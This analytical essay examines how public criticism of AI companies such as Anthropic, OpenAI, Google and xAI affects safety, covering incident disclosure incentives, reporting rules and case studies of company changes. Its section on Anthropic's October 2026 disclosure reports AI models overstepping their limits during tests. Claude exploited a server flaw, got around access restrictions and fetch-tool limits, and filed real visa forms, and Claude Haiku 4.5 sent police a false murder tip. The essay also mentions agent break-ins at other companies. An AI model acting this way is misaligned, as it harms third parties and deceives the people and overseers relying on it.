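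On 18 November, officials from five Democratic-led states pressed Anthropic to explain how it could warn of catastrophe while selling shares. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) reported this at 20:50 Chinese time, before dawn in San Francisco, so the officials almost certainly hadn't seen the statement when they acted.

Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic's index entry* (2026) reports that on 8 December, financial leaders from five states asked the companies that run stock indexes to delay adding Anthropic. Many pension savers own funds that automatically buy every company in an index, so they would become part-owners of Anthropic without choosing to. The officials cited the risk to investors and the volatility of SpaceX's shares. These are ordinary financial worries, and there is no sign that the MisAnthropic Statement prompted them.

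### Did money keep other critics quiet?

Hendrycks has claimed that some groups agreed with the statement privately but would not sign because they feared for their relationships or funding. No direct evidence of this, such as an email, a warning from a donor or an account from one of the groups, appears to have become public. Few of the safety researchers who refused to sign have given their reasons. Their silence fits Hendrycks's account, but people rarely explain why they didn't sign something.

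Some groups do have a financial reason to be careful about criticising Anthropic. In a hostile post on X, Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures, the foundation of the early Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier. He said that the stock made up most of the foundation's portfolio and that the foundation was by far the largest funder of a network of safety groups. Nobody seems to have confirmed his figures. If they are roughly right, many people whose job is to scrutinise Anthropic depend on a donor who gets richer as Anthropic grows.

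Bass thinks this money makes safety groups exaggerate the danger of AI, whereas Hendrycks thinks fear of losing funding makes them reluctant to criticise Anthropic. Both could be true of the same group, since it could exaggerate the danger of AI in general while avoiding criticism of the company that made its donor rich.

METR has published findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic, although Bass says it is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll". Its report on the speed of Anthropic's research gave the Future of Life Institute some of its best evidence against the company. Mowshowitz also notes that METR questioned the methods behind one of Anthropic's risk reports, though it agreed that the risk was low. The money might still affect which questions METR asks or how gently it words its conclusions, and that would be much harder to detect.

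None of the 92 people named on the statement's website lists METR, Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours or Encode as an affiliation. Fear of losing funding is one possible reason, but METR also needs access to the companies it tests, and 80,000 Hours, which recommends some jobs at Anthropic, may have disagreed with the statement. Encode was evidently not too afraid to speak, since Encode's Calvin had criticised Anthropic in detail a month earlier.

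Some signatories had financial interests of their own. Wolf's company hosts open models that compete with Claude, and Babuschkin runs another AI company. Readers ought to know about these interests and about Moskovitz's shares, but they don't make the signatories or METR wrong.

Researchers could test Hendrycks's claim by anonymously surveying staff at safety organisations about whether they agreed with the statement, whether anyone had invited them to sign it and, if they had refused, why. The organisations could also publish how much of their income comes from donors with large holdings in AI companies.

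## Does public criticism make safety work harder?

Some people may avoid criticising Anthropic for fear of losing funding, but others hold back because they think public attacks make AI companies less safe. Accurate criticism could have this effect as easily as unfair criticism. A company that is criticised over information it disclosed may disclose less next time, even if it deserved the criticism. For most of the harms people worry about, the evidence is a few cases or one person's testimony. Reduced disclosure is the most serious worry, because companies know things about their models that outsiders often cannot discover.

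### Access, candour and recruitment

Outside researchers can test an unreleased model only if its maker lets them. A company might refuse the next request from a testing group that embarrassed it, and other groups might then soften their reports. There seems to be no well-documented case of a frontier developer cutting off a testing group for this reason. In August 2026, outside tests revealed more attacks by AI models on real systems, including 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties during British safety tests. In response, an OpenAI spokesperson called independent testing "essential", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The closest thing to a withdrawal is that xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest survey after earlier poor grades, though it may have had other reasons.

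A group might tone down a report to protect its access, and it would have no reason to tell anyone. But companies also limit access for reasons unrelated to criticism. In an online debate in 2024, an Anthropic employee asked how a company should choose among dozens of would-be auditors when there were no agreed standards for auditing AI. He also worried that a tester might leak privileged access to a model.

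The same employee gave the best first-hand evidence that criticism discourages staff from speaking candidly. He said most of his colleagues rarely discussed their work online because it was exhausting and people treated any slip of memory as a lie. He also said a vocal minority made AI safety circles "the most hostile and least charitable environment" he spent time in. He had several colleagues check his comments before he posted them, but much of that checking was to protect confidential information, which he would have had to do even if the critics had been polite.

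One critic replied that the work was stressful because Anthropic's plan made little sense and was therefore hard to defend. Another said employees kept telling her that Anthropic's decisions would look better if she knew what was happening behind the scenes, a claim she had no way to check. Both replies have some merit, but neither gives a tired employee a reason to post again.

Anthropic's staff became more candid after Jacob Coxon resigned, with Evan Hubinger and several colleagues saying openly that AI might kill everyone. Severe public criticism therefore does not always silence insiders, and can give them an occasion to speak. They may not continue, though, because many readers reacted to their honesty with horror instead of thanks.

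Criticism might also deter safety-minded people from jobs where they could do a lot of good. Nobody has published figures on how many candidates have turned down safety jobs because of a company's reputation. Anthropic does not appear to be short of such people, since Joe Carlsmith worried that it already had too many. A shortage would matter more at xAI, where a few careful engineers might make a large difference. Candidates who stay away can also work for a government testing institute or an independent group, so the loss to safety is smaller than the loss to the company. Critics also want to discourage people from building more powerful models, so they would count that effect as a success.

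### Do warnings speed up the race?

Warnings about AI can attract people who want to build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about superintelligence, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, but as a co-founder of OpenAI, he was in a position to know why it began.

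That effect was probably largest when few investors had heard of artificial general intelligence. After Anthropic's record share sale, investors learn little from another warning that AI might be powerful. The mechanism also applies only to some kinds of criticism. Investors may be excited to hear that a model could overpower humanity, but probably not that OpenAI threatened to take back its employees' shares.

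### What Anthropic disclosed in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described a series of mishaps in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had done four kinds of things on real websites that it should not have done:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms.
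- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them.

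The case that drew the most anger was a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

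Anthropic said the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in the summer. It turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its monitoring worked. That protects other people's websites but could make the tests less realistic. A source told Axios that testers had used live access in the summer's tests to get a realistic picture of what models could do.

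### How people reacted

The Philadelphia police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior officials responsible for AI, described the wider set of incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the group's full statement, which warned that the government would not tolerate delayed notification.

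ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives enough dates to divide up the delay.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 9 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 2 |

Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, wrote that the police had gone uninformed "for months". This is literally true, since they heard about the tip after 81 days, but it makes it sound as if Anthropic chose to hide it. Anthropic itself did not know about the tip for 72 of those days.

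The police were right to complain about Anthropic's failure to notice. A company that lets a model act on random websites should check what the model does there, and should not need ten weeks to find out that the model has lied to the police. The nine days are a smaller fault, but not a trivial one. Unless Anthropic already knew about the spam filter, it had to assume that detectives might be following a false lead.

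However, the tip was one anonymous message in a spam folder, and the police would almost certainly never have learned about it if Anthropic had kept quiet. Other companies could see that Anthropic had volunteered an embarrassing fact and got a headline about furious police, and some may have concluded that Anthropic would have been better off saying nothing.

### The penalty for disclosure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 10 units of trust and business if it discloses an incident, and 40 if it hides the incident and outsiders discover it. If the chance of discovery is p, a company that hides the incident loses 40p on average. A company that considers only these losses will therefore disclose when 40p is greater than 10, or when p is above 25 per cent.

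Suppose critics give companies credit for coming forward, so that the harm to a company from disclosure falls to 4. The company will disclose when 40p is greater than 4, which means when p, the chance of discovery, is above 10 per cent. It would then disclose an incident with a 15 per cent chance of discovery, which it would have kept secret under the harsher treatment. Punishing concealment more severely can produce the same threshold.

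| How outsiders respond | Cost of disclosure | Cost of exposure after hiding | Company discloses if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh on disclosure | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Credit for disclosure | 4 | 40 | 10% |
| Harsher on concealment | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Credit for disclosure and harsher on concealment | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Credit for disclosure gives a company less reason to prevent incidents, because each one does it 4 units of harm instead of 10. Harsher treatment of concealment brings the threshold down to 10 per cent without weakening that incentive, because an honest company still suffers 10 units of harm for each incident. Critics who fear being too soft on a careless company can therefore keep criticising the incident and save their harshest criticism for cover-ups.

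Neither change would have been enough in Philadelphia if the chance of discovery was, say, 2 per cent. The expected loss from hiding the tip would then have been only 0.8. Anthropic disclosed the tip anyway, so it probably considered more than the chance that the police would find out. It says it believes in being open about what its models do. It may also have feared that an employee would leak the story, or that investors would sue if they learned about such incidents after its share sale. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered, and a company with none of them might have stayed silent.

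The example also assumes that the company knows about the incident. A company can avoid the choice by not looking for incidents. Suppose outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of discovering an incident, and the scandal costs only 20 if the company really didn't know, because carelessness looks better than a cover-up. Not looking then costs 4 on average. Looking and disclosing costs at least 4 even when critics give credit, plus the expense of the search, so the company does better by not looking. If critics treated a failure to look as severely as a cover-up, not looking would cost 8, and the company would do better to search as long as the search cost less than 4.

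Searching for incidents takes a lot of work and can miss some. Anthropic checked about 481 million records of model activity for incidents like the summer's break-ins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Its July review had missed a batch of test runs. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found the batch only in August, while gathering material for METR, and that it contained a fourth break-in, from January. An outside investigation can therefore reveal more than the investigator finds, because the company has to go through its own files to prepare.

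There is little sign so far that criticism has stopped companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic began its first review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, and urged other developers to do the same. It published further reports in August, September and October, and in September released the full record of one attack for others to study. But these disclosures do not show how many incidents companies have kept secret.

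OpenAI's announcement is weaker evidence of openness than Anthropic's October report, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. OpenAI also faced more severe consequences. In September a public interest law group sued the company, arguing that it "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop further hacking, and OpenAI considers the case without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A company's lawyers may see the case as a reason to say less next time. But somebody might well have sued even if OpenAI had said nothing, since Hugging Face knew about the attack.

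### What critics and lawmakers can do about it

Journalists and campaigners can give credit for disclosure without praising the company. They can say early in an article that the company found and reported the incident itself, report separately how long it took to notice the incident and how long it took to tell the victims, and ask its rivals whether they have searched for similar incidents. That would also meet Richard Ngo's demand that critics name the standard a company has failed to meet. The number of incidents is a poor standard because the company that searches hardest will usually find the most.

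Asking every critic to be fair is unreliable, though, and a victim owes the company no credit. The Philadelphia police had no duty to consider what OpenAI would learn from their statement. Mandatory reporting is more dependable because it can change companies' incentives without relying on critics' restraint. It also keeps an honest company from looking worse than its rivals merely because it was the only one to disclose.

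The White House moved in this direction on the day of Anthropic's report, when the Super Intelligence Force announced that every AI company must immediately disclose incidents and repair the damage, and called this "not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the task force named no penalty for companies that don't comply. Within days it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on handling incidents.

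In the example, a fine of 60 for concealment would raise the cost of exposure from 40 to 100 and lower the threshold to 10 per cent. Exposure would have to cost 500 before a purely self-interested company would report something with only a 2 per cent chance of discovery. Very large fines are hard to impose, so a reporting law also needs ways to raise the chance of discovery, such as inspections, whistleblower protection and evaluators with access to a company's records.

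California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. It mainly concerns deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so it probably would not cover a false tip that hurt nobody. A broader definition would produce more warnings, but it might also give officials too many trivial reports to handle. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

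A government can also encourage reporting by limiting penalties for those who report. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many accidental violations if a pilot promptly files a safety report. In September, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told AI companies that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility", according to Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. The Super Intelligence Force later urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The two positions are compatible if companies that report avoid some official penalties but must still compensate the people they harm.

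The law professor Zephyr Teachout distrusts this kind of bargain. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she complains that AI companies say their products may be catastrophically dangerous and then ask for special treatment, including immunity from laws against collusion and exemption from state laws. She has a point, because a company that could escape all liability by reporting would have little reason to be careful. Any legal reward should therefore be for prompt reporting and should not excuse the recklessness that caused the incident.

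Another proposal, from Dattani (2026) in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, is for developers to jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards and have companies review one another's incidents. Each company would have a reason to examine its rivals' mistakes closely, since it would help pay for them. Companies might also tell the insurer things they would not tell a newspaper. But the public would then learn less unless the insurer had to publish its findings. Hoefer argues that AI harms are easier to deal with when everybody works from the same facts.

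### How criticism could help safety

Public criticism can give people inside a company more bargaining power. A safety manager who wants to delay a product has to argue against the money it would earn. If a careless release would also bring weeks of bad headlines, the manager has a commercial argument as well as a moral one. There is little direct evidence of how such conversations go, because they are private, but OpenAI's exit agreements offer a hint. By its own account, the company had known about the clause on cancelling shares for weeks, but removed it only after Kelsey Piper's article. Publication put anyone at OpenAI who wanted the clause gone in a much stronger position.

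Criticism can also penalize companies for breaking promises. In November, Anthropic still faced complaints about the commitment to pause that it had dropped in February. The prospect of such complaints did not stop it from dropping the commitment, so the penalty was evidently too small to outweigh competition. A larger penalty might keep companies to their word, but it might also lead them to promise less.

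The most easily observed benefit is that lawmakers and officials learn of a problem. The White House announced its reporting requirement within hours of hearing from Anthropic. The facts came from the company, not a critic, but months of public alarm had made them harder for officials to ignore. This is another reason to keep disclosure easy, because governments will struggle to write good rules about incidents they never hear of.

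### Should outsiders ration their pressure on Anthropic?

Some people in AI safety think critics have limited influence and should be careful how they use it. In 2024 a researcher who tracked AI companies' safety practices published a list of about 20 requests for Anthropic, on subjects from outside audits to its non-disparagement agreements. He considered Anthropic the best frontier developer on safety, and chose it because it was the most likely to listen. Two and a half days later he added that publishing the list had been "a poor use of everyone's attention".

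When he later complained that Anthropic had published only about five safety papers that year, another reader asked whether this was the best use of "pressuring-Anthropic points". The question implies that a company's leaders will stop listening after a certain number of requests. A list of 20 requests also lets a company grant the easy ones and ignore the rest.

Others objected that a discussion forum exists to find out what is true, and that people would ask fewer useful questions if they had to show that each one was strategically important. One participant agreed that somebody with a 30-minute meeting with an Anthropic executive should choose topics carefully, but saw no reason to do the same in an online conversation. This distinction is sensible because a meeting has limited time, whereas asking about published papers online doesn't stop anyone from asking about audits.

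Rationing criticism makes more sense for campaigns that need public attention, since most voters will not follow 20 complaints about one company. Researchers have little reason to ration evidence. If they find that a company has broken a promise, they should publish the finding even when a bigger scandal is in the news, because employees and regulators may need it later.

The pressure may also be mistaken. One safety researcher thought it had sometimes been good that Anthropic's leaders were under little pressure from their staff, because people in AI safety often hold strong opinions for rather arbitrary reasons. He thought it was probably good, for example, that Anthropic had advanced AI capabilities. Others in the same discussion disagreed strongly. A company that gave in to every confident critic would have to follow contradictory advice.

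### Cooperate with the companies or oppose them?

These disputes draw on an older argument about whether safety researchers should treat AI companies as partners or opponents. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in his August 2022 essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He observed that environmentalists and oil companies are usually enemies, whereas people who feared AI and people who built it were often friends and moved between the same jobs. One explanation he considered was that the leading developers took safety unusually seriously, so slowing them might let less careful companies or China overtake them. Another was that a public fight could turn AI researchers against safety and end the cooperation that safety work depended on.

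Katja Grace of AI Impacts published "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" that December. She thought the safety community had dismissed slowing AI too quickly, partly because people imagined it meant something extreme. She suggested that researchers could decline to make AI more powerful, and could try to convince colleagues and funders that the danger was real. She pointed out that societies had held back other valuable technologies, such as some kinds of human genetic modification. She also questioned whether a race makes sense for anyone if the winner's AI is likely to kill the winner too.

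Grace's position is less hostile than the word "opposition" suggests, since trying to persuade AI researchers to slow down assumes that they also want to survive. By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies had endorsed some form of pacing, which made her proposal look less extreme. Such endorsements would have been hard to imagine when the two essays appeared.

Alexander's worry about making enemies has some support. OpenAI subpoenaed groups that had merely opposed its restructuring. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has said that Anthropic should face harsh criticism. Leaders evidently differ in how they take criticism, so it risks antagonising some of them but not all. Cooperation does not guarantee protection from attack either. METR works closely with the companies and was still a target of the September backlash.

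Different organisations can also do different jobs. A group needs a company's trust to inspect its secret records, but not to campaign for a treaty. Combining the two roles can be easier than people fear. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, yet most of the companies it grades still answer its survey.

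## When has criticism changed what a company does?

AI companies revise their reports, policies and plans all the time, so a company will sometimes do what its critics wanted for reasons of its own. Four tests help to decide whether the critics deserve credit:

- The criticism came before the company decided on the change.
- The company, or somebody who took part in the decision, cites the criticism.
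- No other cause, such as a new law, an accident or an ordinary product schedule, explains the change as well.
- The change lasted.

Only the test of timing is necessary, since a complaint cannot cause an earlier decision. A company may refuse to acknowledge critics who influenced it, or thank critics for a change it had already planned. Whether a change lasted is better evidence of its value than of its cause. OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements in May 2024 comes close to passing all four tests, and few other cases come as close.

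### Google's late safety report

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their models before deploying them, and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in the testing. The promises were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use its new model Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, but published nothing about safety tests. Developers normally put such information in a model card, which describes how they built and tested a model. The dates below come mostly from PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*.

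| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model |
| 9 April | Fortune reports that the missing safety report seems to break Google's promises |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version, essentially the same model, with a six-page model card that mentions no outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds that outside testers took part, but does not name them |
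| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | British legislators publish a letter of complaint |

Critics quickly noticed that Google had released a model without a safety report, and Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Google later published a model card but did not credit its critics. It had already said on 2 April that a report was coming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*), so it would have published something eventually.

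Criticism may have made Google publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner. Google's head of product for Gemini had told TechCrunch that the card would come when the model was generally available, which happened in June. The first card came out in April, a week after Fortune's article. Google's addition to the card on 28 April is stronger evidence that criticism had an effect, because Fortune had asked Google about outside testing and received no direct answer. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) had also quoted an expert who called the first card "meager".

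The legislators' letter came too late to have caused any of this. PauseAI volunteers had emailed their MPs to ask for support. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from Westminster and the devolved parliaments, and TIME noted that they included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

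Google replied that it was keeping its promises, but offered neither a definition nor a timetable. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson also said the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the company's models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". In April, Google had avoided saying whether the institute had tested that model, so the letter seems to have prompted one small disclosure on the day it appeared.

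Google's reporting has since improved. It released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published the model card the same month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes itself as fuller than earlier cards, and a separate report, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covers severe risks. The launch announcement named the British institute and several private testers, although a comment on Mowshowitz's blog complained about how little the public could learn about outside testing. The card for the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed in February 2026.

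By the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the law was a better explanation for its reporting than embarrassment. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The requirement did not bind Google until January 2026, after the release, but Google knew it was coming.

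### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a safety report. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", TechCrunch reported. Barak said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor.

xAI's rivals have an obvious interest in making it look bad, but they also know what a safety report involves and how little effort it takes to publish one. Other developers had fallen short too. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model", and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one, Nolan notes.

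Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was then advising xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities. If so, it only had to write up the results. xAI published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's release, with results on honesty, refusal of harmful requests and knowledge that could help someone build weapons. It also published a revised safety framework, which it had promised for May.

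xAI did not say that its critics had prompted any of this. It also had other reasons to publish. The day before Grok 4's release, the version of Grok that runs on X had praised Hitler, and the company needed to repair its reputation. On 31 July xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which asks them to document their tests for regulators. But the European rules gave models already on the market two more years to comply, so they did not require a public card for Grok 4 that August. Criticism from rivals probably helped, though nobody outside xAI can say how much.

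xAI kept publishing model cards at least until November, when it released one with Grok 4.1. It still received an F in the AI Safety Index the following summer, which suggests that a company can publish model cards without becoming much more careful.

### OpenAI and its non-profit

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the organisation, including the business that sells ChatGPT. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its owners' profits against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have received shares but lost control. Some investors favoured the change, and SoftBank could cut billions of dollars from a planned investment if OpenAI did not restructure in time.

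Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, and Encode supported his request for a court order to stop its conversion to a for-profit company. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked the court to let them submit their own objections. That month more than 30 people, including former staff, legal scholars and Geoffrey Hinton, signed "Not For Private Gain", an open letter to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

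Critics of OpenAI's restructuring chose well in appealing to two state attorneys general. American charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and a state's attorney general can sue to enforce this. Control of OpenAI was arguably its parent charity's most valuable asset. OpenAI could ignore an open letter, but it could hardly complete the restructuring if either attorney general fought it.

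On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the company made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. This is the clearest acknowledgement in any of these cases that criticism influenced a company's decision. The decision also seemed to go against the wishes of OpenAI's investors, so an ordinary business motive is hard to find.

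The critics' influence is harder to separate from that of the attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general told a court in December 2024, four months before the open letter, that she was reviewing the plan. She might have objected without any campaign, since supervising charities was her job. The critics gave her office legal arguments and made it embarrassing for her to do nothing. Her power is probably better seen as the way their criticism took effect than as a rival explanation for the result.

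The concession lasted, partly because it became a legal obligation. When OpenAI completed its revised restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general did not oppose the restructuring, but they obtained conditions, including that a safety committee of the non-profit could stop the release of a dangerous model. Critics did not get everything they wanted, since OpenAI abolished the limit on investors' profits. Nearly the same people also sat on both boards, so the non-profit's control may be weaker than it looks.

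### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic changed its position more recently, after critics attacked its draft AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some newer ideas were not ready to be written into legal language. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept.

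Six weeks later, Dario Amodei set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They differ from the draft on the points that critics had attacked:

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators without a licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| When the government can block a model | When it shows a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | When the risk to the public is "unacceptable", under a defined administrative process |
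| State laws | Overrides some of them | States are free to go further in most areas |

Amodei also wants companies to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally. He would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the new law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him about liability and state laws.

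The criticism came before the change, and Amodei had acknowledged in October that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. Some of the change may reflect the unfinished work that Cimino described. But Anthropic could decide whether it wanted to override state laws without any new ideas about pacing, so the critics probably deserve credit on that point. Whether the change lasts depends on what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when Congress negotiates legislative text.

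### Anthropic delays a training run

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that the next generation required a higher standard of security and alignment than it had reached. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the delay would mainly give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had led to the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

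The company took several other voluntary steps, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which made some launches late.
- It limited its own use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.
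- It began moving more than 100 technical employees, including senior leaders, from making models more capable to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved.
- It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future models.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project instead estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Their model gave a median delay of two to three days, though they think this slightly underestimates the effect.

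The two claims are compatible because a company that loses six weeks may lose much of its lead while AI research as a whole barely slows down. Even at Anthropic, smaller-scale research continues, and Rojas reports that Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay. When the big run begins, it will probably use better methods than it would have in November.

The 14-day wait got less attention but may matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if it applied throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. None of these estimates counts the benefit of better security, which was the main purpose of the delay. A six-week delay could be worthwhile if it stopped someone from stealing the model.

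It is unclear whether Anthropic's critics caused the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports it alongside the protest at Anthropic's headquarters and the MisAnthropic Statement. But the statement and the protest came on 18 and 19 November, and Anthropic had planned to start training that month. Amodei wrote only that the company had decided "recently", so it may have decided before either event. Jacob Coxon's resignation and the attention that followed certainly came early enough to have influenced the decision.

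There are also strong explanations other than criticism. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, gives as its first reason for slowing down that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration appeared on 5 November, and days later the company said it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up its research. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had started moving about 150 product engineers to security in April, five months before Coxon resigned.

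Anthropic has acknowledged the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as an influence on its thinking about pace. When it announced its summer training pause, it mentioned that many of its employees and some of its leaders had signed the letter, and promised to say how it would contribute to that effort. Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be a researcher at OpenAI, wondered whether the summer pauses at both companies were a success for the letter, and added that next time they should act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Both pauses had followed break-ins, which explain them at least as well as the letter does. The November delay is closer to what Roon asked for, because by Amodei's account no incident prompted it.

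One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the pause was safety-washing. He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next several weeks refining them anyway. Another reader thought a whistleblower would soon expose a fake pause. A better check would be for the evaluators inside Anthropic to report when the company had originally scheduled the training run and how it used the computers instead.

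Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have been responding to the delay itself or to unconfirmed rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. If caution raises the share price, a delay is weaker evidence that a company is making a sacrifice for safety than it seems.

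### How the cases compare

| Change | Did criticism come first? | Did the company acknowledge it? | Other plausible causes | Did it last? | Credit to critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Yes | No | A report was already planned | Yes, with help from new laws | Some, for speed |
| Google's confirmation that the British institute tested its models | Yes | Only by answering the letter | None obvious | Partly | Good, for a small change |
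| xAI's Grok 4 card | Yes | No | Other scandals, European rules | At least to November 2025 | Probable |
| OpenAI's non-profit keeps control | Yes | Yes | The attorneys general might have acted anyway | Yes | Strong, shared with them |
| Anthropic's position on a federal law | Yes | In part | Work still in progress | Too early to tell | Probable |
| Anthropic's training delay | Partly | No | Faster progress, worries about theft | Too early to tell | Uncertain |

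Something changed in each of these cases, so they can't show how often criticism succeeds. Many campaigns had no visible result, including the hunger strikes of 2025. Companies sometimes move in the opposite direction, as Anthropic did when it weakened its commitment to pause.

### Protests, boycotts and ratings in other industries

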